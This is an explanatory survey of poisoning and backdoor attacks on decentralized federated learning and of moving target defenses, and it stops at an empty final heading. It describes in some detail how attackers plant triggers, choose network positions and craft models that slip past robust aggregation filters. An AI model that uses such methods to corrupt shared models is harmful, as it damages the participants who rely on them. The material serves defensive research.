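# Moving target defenses against poisoning attacks in decentralized federated learning with non-IID data

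## What are decentralized federated learning, non-IID data and moving target defense?

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that stays with its owners. Participants such as phones, hospitals or factory sensors each train a model on their own data and share only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Usually, a central server collects and combines these parameters. Decentralized federated learning (DFL) has no central server. Each participant, called a node, sends its parameters directly to its neighbors in a network and combines the parameters it receives with its own.

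Decentralization also helps attackers, because no central server checks the models. A malicious node can send its neighbors a poisoned model, altered to ruin their predictions or plant a hidden behavior in them, and each neighbor has to decide on its own whether to trust it. The natural defense of discarding models that look unlike the others works poorly when honest nodes hold different kinds of data (non-IID data), because their models then differ too. To get around this, *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) proposed that nodes keep changing which neighbors they exchange models with and which formula they use to combine them. The general idea, borrowed from network security, is called moving target defense (MTD).

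### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google described the server-based version of federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the devices. Those devices train on their own data and return their updated parameters, which the server averages before starting the next round. The raw data never leaves the device, but all communication passes through the server, which can become a bottleneck and halts training if it fails. In *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning*, Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues (2026) report that most applications still work this way, and they trace the serverless alternative to a 2018 proposal.

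A round of DFL has three steps. Each node first trains its model on its own data for a few passes. It then sends the parameters to its neighbors and receives theirs. Finally it aggregates: it computes new parameters from its own and the received ones, and training resumes from there in the next round. If $w_j$ is the parameter vector of node $j$ after local training, and $N_i$ is the set containing node $i$ and its neighbors, the simplest form of aggregation is a weighted average,

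$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}\, w_j ,$$

with weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. These vectors are long. Even the small network that Feng and colleagues train on handwritten digits has about 235,000 parameters. Their framework inserts two further steps between exchange and aggregation, in which a node rates the models it has received and may change its neighbors or its formula.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can fail if the networks started from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on the full training set than either network alone. DFL systems also usually start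 all nodes from identical parameters, a convention that *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) adopts from server-based learning.

Each node in DFL finishes training with its own model, and no round produces a single shared one. The models are similar only to the extent that repeated averaging has made them so. Published results for DFL systems are therefore normally averages over nodes, which can hide one or two nodes that perform very badly.

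In simulations with three to eight participants, Medjadji and colleagues found that DFL was more accurate than server-based learning. DFL stayed above 97 percent on handwritten digits, while server-based learning fell from 94.45 percent with three participants to 89.83 percent with eight. The server-based runs finished sooner, in 18 to 22 minutes against 31 to 43. The accuracy gap is somewhat suspect because every node had a link to every other and held the same mix of digits. Each node should therefore have computed the same average that a server would, making the two systems about equally accurate. The difference probably comes from how the simulator runs the two modes.

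### Who exchanges models with whom

The topology of a DFL network is the pattern of links between nodes. Three types recur in the experiments on moving target defense, usually with ten nodes. In a fully connected network every node exchanges models with every other. In a ring each node has two neighbors, and in a star one central node has links to all the rest, which have no links among themselves. Simple counting shows how different these are:

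| Topology, ten nodes | Links | Neighbors per node | Rounds until one node's model can influence all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Star | 9 | 9 for the center, 1 for the rest | 1 from the center, 2 from the rest |

More links spread parameters faster, including poisoned ones, but they also increase traffic. The fully connected network requires 90 model transmissions per round, compared with 20 in the ring. The extra traffic improves accuracy. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, with unevenly divided data and no attacker, Feng and colleagues measured an F1-score (a measure of correct classification, at most 1) of 0.584 in the fully connected network, 0.487 in the star and 0.445 in the ring. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) also reports that every method it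 compared lost considerable accuracy in a ring with unreliable radio links.

The word "star" can be confusing because it is also used for server-based learning with the server in the middle, as in *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025). Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Federated Learning Deployments* that the center of a DFL star is an ordinary participant with its own data. In their version, only the center aggregates. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, every node trains and aggregates, so an outer node combines exactly two models, its own and the center's.

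### IID and non-IID data

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across nodes when every node's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling a dataset thoroughly and dividing it among the nodes has roughly this effect. The loss on one node's data then equals, on average, the loss on all nodes' data. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID whenever this equality fails, and note that a node's own loss can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

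Real data are rarely IID, since a phone holds one person's photographs and a hospital holds one district's records. *Improving the Model Robustness of DFL in Non-IID Environment* (Zeng, 2024), a Zurich master's thesis on the same defense, lists five ways in which data can differ between nodes. Nodes may hold different versions of the same thing (one person writes a bold 3, another a slender one), or hold the classes in different proportions. The same label may cover things that look different from place to place, as "building" does in Western and Eastern countries. Two people may label the same picture differently. Some nodes may also have far more data than others. The experiments on moving target defense concentrate on unequal class proportions, because those are easy to produce in a controlled way.

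The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. Its parameter α sets how equal the shares tend to be. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to generate a continuous range of cases: as α grows without limit all nodes receive identical class proportions, and as α approaches zero each node receives a single class. Three values matter for the experiments on moving target defense: 100, 0.5 and 0.1. For ten classes, with α as the parameter of every class, the standard formulas for the distribution give these figures for a node:

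| α | Typical deviation of a class's share from 10% | Classes that each make up under 1% of the node's data, on average | Chance that two random images from the node show the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12 percentage points | 2.3 of 10 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 21 percentage points | 6.2 of 10 | 55% |

At α = 100, each of the ten nodes holds all ten classes in nearly equal amounts. At α = 0.5, a typical node has a few large classes, several small ones, and about two that are almost missing. At α = 0.1, one or two classes dominate and most of the others hardly occur. Zeng labels α = 0.5 "severe", which fairly describes the harm to training, but on these figures the nodes still share many of their classes. Nodes with almost no classes in common appear closer to α = 0.1.

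α does not mean the same thing in every paper. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the table's convention. Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the classes, so with ten classes each gets a tenth of it, and the chance in the table's last column rises to 70 percent at α = 0.5 and 92 percent at α = 0.1. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) divides each class among the nodes, which also gives the nodes unequal amounts of data. Under that convention, with ten nodes, the table's figures describe how each class is spread over the network. Feng and colleagues report α = 0.5 without stating their convention, so it may not be equivalent to the same value in another paper.

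Uneven data reduce a model's performance even when every node is honest. In the most skewed setting that Hsu and colleagues tried, plain averaging reached only 30.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR10. In Feng and colleagues' fully connected network, also with plain averaging and no attacker, the F1-score on CIFAR10 fell from 0.729 at α = 100 to 0.584 at α = 0.5. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.963 to 0.919. A score under attack should therefore be compared with the attack-free score at the same α rather than with a perfect score of 1.

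### Four aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the formula a node uses to combine its own model with those it receives. The basic rule, McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each model by the amount of data it was trained on, so a model from a node with twice as many images counts double. FedAvg has no protection against a malicious participant.

Median and TrimmedMean treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, where "Byzantine" refers to participants that may behave in any way. Median takes the middle of the received values for each parameter. TrimmedMean removes a fixed fraction β of the values from the top and the same fraction from the bottom, with β below one half, and averages the rest.

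Krum works on whole models. It picks one of them and drops the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give every model a score that measures how closely other models crowd around it. With $n$ models, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the score of model $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $C_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ models closest to $w_i$. The model with the lowest score wins. The restriction to the closest models is essential. If the score ran over all models, two attackers could cooperate: one would send an absurdly distant model to drag the overall average away, and the other would send a model sitting right at that displaced average and win.

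Suppose five nodes with equal amounts of data report the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for a single parameter, and the last value comes from an attacker. FedAvg gives the mean, 2.8, which is far from every honest value. The median is 1.0. TrimmedMean drops one value at each end and averages the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.03. Krum with $f = 1$ scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other values, and selects the value with the lowest score. The scores are 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1, 0.01 for each 1.0, and about 160 for the attacker's 10, so Krum returns 1.0.

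The attacker in this example could have shifted the mean further. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious participant who knows the other values can push any weighted average to any result. For example, the fifth node could make the mean −3 by sending −19.

Krum's guarantee holds only if $2f + 2 < n$. A node in a fully connected network of ten compares ten models, including its own, so it can tolerate three malicious ones. A node in a ring compares three models and can tolerate none. An outer node of a star has only two models, so the sum Krum computes has no terms. Someone must also choose $f$ in advance, and the proof assumes that the honest vectors all come from the same distribution, which non-IID data violate. Median and TrimmedMean have a similar problem with non-IID data. In the example above, all three rules would have suppressed the 10 even if it had come from an honest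 node with unusual data.

### How experiments measure the damage

The poisoned node ratio (PNR) is the share of nodes that the attacker controls. Feng and colleagues test ratios of 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent, or one, three, five and seven malicious nodes in a network of ten. Krum's guarantee allows at most three malicious nodes in a fully connected network of that size. At 50 and 70 percent, the network has no honest majority for any of the robust rules to rely on.

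Their main measure of how well the honest nodes' models still work is the F1-score, which combines two quantities. For a given class, precision is the share of the images assigned to that class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the images in that class that the model finds. The F1-score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

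For attacks meant to ruin predictions in general, Feng and colleagues report the average F1-score of the honest nodes in the final round. With ten classes, the overall F1-score is commonly the average of the ten class scores. On a balanced test set, a model that guesses at random then scores about 0.1, and one that gives the same answer for every image scores about 0.02. Scores this low mean the model has stopped working.

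That number reveals little about a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a mark in the corner of an image. On ordinary images the model may work perfectly well. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore looks only at images with the trigger. It is the share of them that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, leaving out those that belong there anyway. In the formula of Feng and colleagues,

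$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_j c_{j,t} - c_{t,t}}{|B| - c_{t,t}} ,$$

$c_{j,t}$ is the number of images of class $j$ that the model assigns to the target class $t$, and $|B|$ is the number of images with the trigger. If 100 of 1,000 such images truly belong to the target class, and the model assigns those 100 and 450 of the other 900 to that class, the ASR is 450 out of 900, or 50 percent. A better defense has a higher F1-score and a lower ASR.

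The local-only baseline is the performance a node reaches by training only on its own data. A node that does worse than this within the network would be better off leaving it. The comparison is important for any defense that cuts links, since a node that has cut enough of them is training almost alone. The baseline depends heavily on the test. A node that has seen only two of ten classes can get at most 20 percent right on a balanced test of all ten, but it may do very well on new data that resemble its own. Feng and colleagues use the four aggregation rules described above as baselines in their experiments, but not local-only training.

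### Moving target defense

Moving target defense is an idea from network security that dates from about 2009. The addresses, software and settings of a conventional network stay the same, which gives an attacker time to study it and prepare an attack. The defender can remove that advantage by changing the configuration repeatedly. For example, the defender can keep giving machines new IP addresses, the numbers other computers use to reach them, so that an address an attacker recorded yesterday no longer works today. Zeng stresses that the changes must be partly random, since an attacker could learn a fixed schedule, and that machines that change address too often become hard for legitimate users to reach as well. A proactive defense changes the configuration routinely, in DFL every round, while a reactive one waits for a sign of attack. Designers also have to decide what to change and how.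 DFL gives them options that a server-based system does not, because each node has its own neighbors and its own aggregation rule.

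## How do poisoning attacks work when there is no central server?

To carry out a poisoning attack on DFL, an attacker first needs to control at least one node. The attacker can break into an honest participant's device or join the network as an ordinary participant.

*DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán et al., 2024) classifies these poisoning attacks by aim and by means. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall performance. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify particular inputs, for example cats as horses, while still working on others. A backdoor attack causes the error only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be artificial, such as a symbol stamped on an image, or semantic, meaning a naturally occurring feature, such as a striped background behind a car.

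Attackers use two methods, data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels or inputs of the training data and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters after training. Model poisoning is more direct, since data poisoning requires many altered examples to have much effect.

### Label flipping, noise and backdoors

Label flipping is the simplest data poisoning attack. The attacker gives its training images wrong labels, so training moves its model's parameters toward values that produce wrong answers. When an honest neighbor averages this model with its own, the neighbor's parameters move part of the way toward those values. The neighbor's next round of training on correct labels moves them back, so the damage depends on how much of the average comes from attackers.

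Zeng ran this attack on MNIST with α = 0.5, and each malicious node mislabeled all its images. In a fully connected network of ten nodes with FedAvg and no defense, one malicious node did little harm. The honest nodes' F1-score was 0.76 with five malicious nodes and 0.24 with seven.

Label flipping can also be targeted. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates vehicles that jointly train a detector for malicious radio messages, and an attacker who relabels malicious training messages as benign. A vehicle training alone on correct labels missed 23 percent of malicious messages. When the attacker flipped all such labels at the 25 best-connected of the 94 vehicles with data, the jointly trained models missed 55 percent. With 70 vehicles poisoned, they missed 85 percent but still classified 91 percent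 of benign messages correctly, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed the attack.

The simplest model poisoning attack is to add random noise to the parameters before sending them. With Gaussian noise, the attacker sends

$$\tilde{w} = w + \sigma\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $w$ is the trained parameter vector, each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The noise carries no information about the task. It simply overwrites what training has put into the parameters. Averaging ten models divides one attacker's noise by ten, but if $\sigma$ is large enough, what remains still swamps the honest parameters. In Zeng's fully connected network with FedAvg, a single noisy node out of ten brought the F1-score on MNIST down to about 0.02, which means the models had stopped working.

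Noise has two drawbacks for an attacker. It is easy to notice, because small changes to many parameters add up to a large distance. For a model with $d$ parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 485 times $\sigma$ for the digit network with 235,000 parameters. Noise from several attackers also partly cancels out. If $k$ attackers among $n$ averaged models each add independent noise, the typical error per parameter is $\sigma\sqrt{k}/n$. If they all add the same vector, it is $\sigma k/n$, which is twice as large for four attackers.

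In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model both to classify ordinary images and to follow a false rule about the trigger. Zeng stamped an X, ten pixels wide, in the top-left corner of training images of the target digit, 3, to teach the model to associate the X with a 3. After averaging, the honest nodes' models partly contain this association. Their own training does little to remove it, because none of their images has an X in the corner to contradict the rule. In the undefended network, the ASR was 28 percent at a PNR of 10 percent, 95 percent at 30 percent, and 100 percent at both 50 and 70 percent. The F1-score on ordinary images stayed high even with seven malicious nodes.

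The backdoor in Demir and colleagues' vehicle network spread much less easily. Their trigger was a particular position reported in the message. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10 percent of its data made the backdoor work 94 percent of the time. In the network, poisoning ten vehicles raised the average success rate to just over 20 percent, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach 90 percent. The two studies' results are similar when about one node in ten is malicious but diverge at higher ratios, perhaps because the vehicle attacker poisoned only 10 to 20 percent of the data at each node, and because links between moving vehicles were intermittent.

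### How optimized attacks stay close to honest models

Honest models always differ because each is trained on different data and in a different random order. Any test that rejects distant models must therefore tolerate some spread, and a poisoned model within that spread can pass. In an optimized attack, the attacker searches for a change that does as much harm as possible while keeping the poisoned model about as close to the honest models as they are to each other.

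In the earlier aggregation example, four honest nodes reported 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and the attacker's 10 stood out. If the attacker sends 0.9 instead, the value falls within the honest range, and no test on this parameter alone could single it out. The mean moves from 1.0 to 0.98, and TrimmedMean does slightly worse, at 0.97. A shift this small is harmless in one parameter, so the attacker makes small shifts in a great many parameters, all chosen to increase the loss, and repeats them every round.

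Three attacks of this kind, all from research on server-based learning, serve as standard comparisons and differ in how they define "close". "A little is enough" (LIE) measures the shift in each parameter relative to its standard deviation across the models the attacker knows. Min-Max keeps the poisoned model's distance from every honest model below the largest distance between any two honest models. Min-Sum places a similar limit on the sum of squared distances. All three need an estimate of the honest models, which attackers can get by training some models honestly.

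### How poison travels

In server-based learning, a poisoned model that gets past the server reaches every participant in the next round, whereas in DFL it spreads from neighbor to neighbor. This is easiest to see if we replace each model with a single number and leave out training.

Five nodes form a ring, and each honest node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its two neighbors' values. The four honest nodes start at 1, while the attacker ignores what it receives and always sends 10. In the first round, the attacker's two neighbors each compute (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4. The other two honest nodes have only honest neighbors and stay at 1. In the second round, the attacker's neighbors compute (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5, and the other two compute (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. These two nodes never exchanged anything with the attacker, but honest nodes following the protocol passed its influence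 on to them.

| Round | Ring: attacker's neighbors | Ring: two links away | Fully connected: every honest node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 9.0 |

In the fully connected network, all four honest nodes receive the attacker's value at once, but each mixes it with four honest values, compared with two for the attacker's neighbors in the ring. The ring therefore delays the attack's effect on distant nodes but exposes the attacker's neighbors to a stronger one. Without training, every honest value eventually reaches 10 in both networks because the attacker is the only node whose value never changes.

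Training changes this outcome because it keeps pulling honest models back toward what their own data support. If training moves every honest node halfway back to 1 after each averaging step, the honest nodes settle at about 2.9 next to the attacker and 1.5 two links away. The poison then weakens with distance. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reports the same pattern in a ring with a backdoor planted at one node, where the attack success rate was highest near the source and faded after some hops.

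### What the missing server changes

A server receives all the models and can compare them. A DFL node sees only its neighbors' models, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, call a "partial view" of the system. The share of attackers among its neighbors may be very different from the PNR. A server with a robust aggregation rule might handle three malicious nodes in ten. But if the ten nodes form a ring and the three are placed at random, each honest node has about an 8 percent chance that both its neighbors are malicious. At a PNR of 50 percent, the chance is 28 percent. Such a node has two malicious models to compare with its own honest one, whatever the share of attackers in the whole network. Nodes could share information to widen their view, but then attackers could also send false reports about honest nodes, which *PoCQ* (2026)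 describes as bad-mouthing.

An attacker in DFL also sees more than one in server-based learning, where participants normally receive only the averaged model. Its neighbors send it their individual models, which it can use to estimate what an honest model looks like.

The attacker can also send a different model to each neighbor. A server prevents this by sending everyone the same average. In DFL, the attacker's neighbors are unlikely to notice the difference unless they compare the models they received.

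*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, a study of attacks on privacy, combined these advantages in a 2022 attack called state override. An attacker who knows all the other models a victim will average can choose its own model to produce any result it wants. In the ring above, the attacker could bring a neighbor to 10 in one round by sending 28, because (28 + 1 + 1)/3 = 10. It would have to send a different number to a neighbor with different inputs. The attacker must see the victim's other inputs and send its own model last, which is hard in a large, sparse network.

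In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) turned the idea into an attack on the models' performance and added a second attack, the sandtrap. In the sandtrap, the attacker sends one victim a model that cancels out everything the victim's other neighbors contribute, so the victim learns only from its own data. The other nodes receive a model that leaves out the victim's contribution.

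They tested both attacks with eight honest nodes and one attacker on MNIST, with the digits divided by class. The honest nodes defended themselves by clipping, which limits how far a received model can move a node's own model. Clipping slowed the attacks but didn't stop them. In a grid-like network with a fixed clipping limit, average accuracy was 87.0 percent without an attack and 9.8 percent under state override. Under the sandtrap, accuracy was 9.2 percent for the victim and 49.4 percent for the others.

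Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralized learning can never be more robust than server-based learning. Their argument about what attackers can do is sound, but it depends on the server being honest, and in their experiments the attacker knew every message in the network. They also give less weight to an advantage of DFL. An honest node that rejects a poisoned model protects the nodes behind it as well as itself, whereas a server's mistake affects everyone.

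### Two attacks designed for DFL

State override can require extreme values like the 28 above. Researchers have since designed attacks for DFL that need less knowledge or produce models that stand out less.

*DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attackers know only the models of the nodes they control. These nodes train normally and pool their models. Because the attackers cannot see the honest models, they use the differences among their own models as a substitute and find the main direction of those differences. They then reverse the trained parameters and use that direction to adjust the result, so that averaging with honest models will not simply cancel the damage.

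The experiments used ten nodes, four of them malicious, with nearly IID data (α = 100). They covered three datasets, three topologies and four aggregation rules, for a total of 36 settings. These are some of the honest nodes' F1-scores in the fully connected network:

| Dataset and aggregation rule | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | DMPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
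| CIFAR10, FedAvg | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.738 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR10, Krum | 0.231 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.570 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), FedAvg | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.861 |

Feng and colleagues state that DMPA always produced the lowest score, but in their results it did so in only 26 of the 36 settings. LIE did more damage in five CIFAR10 settings, including three of the four ring settings. DMPA also ruined the models in some settings but barely affected them in others, such as FashionMNIST with FedAvg.

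DMPA succeeded against Krum on MNIST with four attackers among ten models, but Krum's guarantee covers at most three. Colluding attackers may also get the best Krum scores by sending similar models. The results do not show how well DMPA works when honest nodes hold different kinds of data, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

*User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead aims to reduce the influence honest participants have on each other. A malicious node collects its neighbors' models and treats them as a graph whose links represent how strongly the models are related. A graph neural network learns these relations and then distorts them. The attacker uses the distorted version to construct a model that raises the loss while staying within limits on distance and on cosine similarity (how closely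 two parameter vectors point in the same direction). The paper assumes that the attacker knows these limits. The attack weakens honest contributions gradually over many rounds, whereas the sandtrap cancels them exactly.

Li and colleagues tested the attack with 40 honest nodes in a ring and in a grid. On CIFAR10 in the ring, the average training loss rose from 3 without attackers to 5 with five attackers and 13 with ten. On MNIST, five attackers raised the loss only from 0.2 to 0.3. The ring, where a node has fewer honest neighbors to dilute a poisoned model, was more vulnerable than the grid. With ten attackers, test accuracy on MNIST was 21.3 percent lower in the ring. The attack also takes little computation, under two seconds per attacker per round even in a larger network of 120 nodes.

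The 49.5 percent reduction in accuracy reported in the abstract is the gap between this attack and a rival one on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The abstract overstates the finding by presenting this gap as the attack's full effect, which would be the drop from an attack-free network. In the larger network, the gap to the same rival was 17.9 percent in the ring and 10.4 percent in the grid. The experiments assume that all honest nodes have similar data, and they use support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers than the neural networks in most DFL experiments.

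### Why the attacker's position matters

With a server, it makes no difference which participants an attacker controls, because all of them connect directly to it. The same is true of a fully connected network with equal weights. In other topologies, some nodes can spread poison much further than others.

Gabrielli and Tolomei measure this with the averaging process itself. Let $W$ be the matrix of averaging weights, so that $W_{ik}$ is the weight node $i$ gives to node $k$'s model. The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ of its $t$-th power is then the weight with which node $k$'s parameters reach node $i$ after $t$ rounds, over all possible paths. For a set $B$ of malicious nodes, a set $H$ of honest ones and $T$ rounds, their influence score is

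$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik} ,$$

the average exposure of an honest node to the attackers over the whole of training. In the five-node ring with two rounds, an attacker's neighbor has an exposure of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 and a node two links away has 0 + 1/9 = 1/9, so the score is 1/3. The attacker looks for the set of nodes with the highest score, which requires knowing the topology but not running any training.

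They tested this on MNIST with IID data, in networks of 50 nodes with five attackers, plain averaging and 30 rounds. Only the attackers' positions varied. In a network with a densely linked core and a sparse periphery, randomly placed attackers lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points and achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.0 percent with a backdoor. When the attackers were placed using the score, the drop was 20.8 points and the ASR 60.6 percent. Position mattered less in a ring of small, tightly linked groups, where no node stands out much, and the ASR rose only from 38.6 to 44.0 percent.

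Taking over the nodes with the most links works well in some networks but poorly in others. In a network where nodes link only to others nearby, it gave an attack success rate of 29.3 percent, slightly below random placement, while placement by the score gave 49.5 percent. Well-connected nodes in such a network tend to be close together, so they poison the same neighbors and don't reach other regions.

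The attackers' positions in the network can also make a defense look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a test of BALANCE, a defense by Fang and colleagues that has each node accept only models close to its own. With four attackers in their original positions in a ring of 20 nodes, a backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.0 percent. Moving the attackers to better positions raised the ASR to 82.4 percent. All of these placements assume that the attacker knows the topology and that the topology stays fixed during training.

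A star network shows the effect in its plainest form. Zeng ran label flipping on MNIST in a star of ten nodes without a defense. The F1-score rose and fell as the number of attackers grew:

| PNR | Center of the star | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | honest | 0.92 |
| 30% | malicious | 0.63 |
| 50% | honest | 0.90 |
| 70% | malicious | 0.58 |

Five attackers at outer nodes did far less harm than three attackers that included the center. Each outer node averages only its own model and the center's, so if all nodes have equal amounts of data, a malicious center supplies half of every honest node's average in every round. When the center is honest, outer attackers can reach the other nodes only through it, and it reduces their influence by averaging their models with its own and those of the honest outer nodes.

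The fully connected network did even worse at PNR 70 percent, with an F1-score of 0.24, for the same reason. Attackers supplied seven of the ten models that each honest node averaged, while an honest outer node in the star still gave half the weight to its own model. Zeng drew the malicious nodes at random once for each ratio and reused that draw in every run, so a different draw could have produced quite different scores.

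## Why do non-IID data make poisoned models harder to detect?

A distance-based filter works only if honest models lie closer to each other than to poisoned ones. According to Feng and colleagues, this assumption depends on all nodes training networks with the same architecture, so that their parameters correspond one to one, and on their data being IID. The designers of a DFL system can impose a common architecture, but they cannot control the data.

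### How uneven data pull honest models apart

Nodes usually start from identical parameters, so honest models differ only because of training. In a digit-recognition network, for example, the last layer normally contains one number per digit, called a bias, that raises or lowers that digit's score for every image. If the untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent, the first training step changes each bias in proportion to the digit's share of the node's data minus 10 percent. A node that holds only 3s raises the bias for 3 by 0.9 units and lowers the other nine by 0.1 units each. A node that holds only 8s does the same for 8.

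The cosine similarity of two such changes, $a$ and $b$, is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the two changes above it is −0.11, so two honest nodes pull these parameters in slightly opposite directions. If an attacker holds only 3s and relabels them all as 8s, its ten biases change exactly as those of the honest node with 8s do. The two nodes' changes differ only in the parameters that process the image itself.

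Feng and colleagues measured the effect on whole models by training three on MNIST, two with normal data and one with flipped labels, and computing the cosine similarity of each pair. With IID data, the similarity was 0.75 between the two honest models and about 0.50 between an honest and a malicious model. With non-IID data, the honest pair fell to 0.59 and the honest-malicious pair rose to 0.54, so the gap shrank from about 0.25 to 0.05. A node with a similarity threshold of 0.65, which works well in the IID case, would reject both the honest and the malicious model in the non-IID case.

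Three models can illustrate this problem but can't show how common it is. Each honest-to-honest figure comes from a single pair, and the only attack was label flipping. Even with non-IID data, the honest pair was still the more similar one, so a well-placed threshold would have worked. A network with seven honest and three malicious nodes has 21 honest pairs and 21 mixed ones. A single threshold separates them only if the least similar honest pair is more similar than the most similar mixed pair, and the test didn't measure that.

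### How honest variation hides an attacker

When honest values spread out, a poisoned value can fall within their range. Suppose that, for a single parameter, three honest nodes report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker reports 2.0. The attacker's value is 0.9 from its nearest neighbor, nine times the distance for each honest value, and almost any rule would catch it. If the honest nodes instead report 0, 1.0 and 2.2, the same 2.0 falls inside the honest range, and including it raises the average from 1.07 to 1.30.

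| Rule | Honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | Honest values 0, 1.0, 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average (the goal) | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Average of all four values | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| TrimmedMean, one value off each end | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Discard the value farthest from the median, average the rest | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Krum, set for one attacker | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 2.0 or 2.2 |

With similar honest values, every robust rule beats the plain average. With spread-out values, every one of them does worse. The rule that discards the most distant value removes the honest 0 and keeps the attacker. Krum picks 2.0 or 2.2, because these are now the closest two values. (Four values are also too few for Krum's guarantee.)

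Robust rules can fail in this way even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an extreme case in which roughly half the participants hold the value +1 and the others −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and Median return +1 or −1, because no participant is representative of the whole. They then trained on MNIST with 20 honest participants and a dataset in which each successive digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy whether or not the data were IID. With non-IID data, Krum fell from 98.0 to 89.9 percent and Median from 97.7 to 80.4 percent. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, scores this low mean that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. (The test images must have had a similar imbalance, or the scores would have been far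 lower.)

They also designed an attack, called mimic, that exploits this weakness. All the attackers choose one honest participant and send exact copies of its model update. The copies give that participant's data too much weight, and no test of the updates can reject them without rejecting the original. With five attackers among 25 participants, the results on MNIST were:

| Rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
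|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Their remedy, bucketing, makes the inputs more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and passes only the averages to the rule. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose to 78.6 percent for Median and 53.2 percent for Krum. However, one attacker contaminates its whole group, so the share of bad inputs can double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping reduces the differences between inputs only on average. In some rounds it may not reduce them at all, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. Bucketing is also of little use to a DFL node in a ring, which has only three models to group.

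### Why no filter can remove the error

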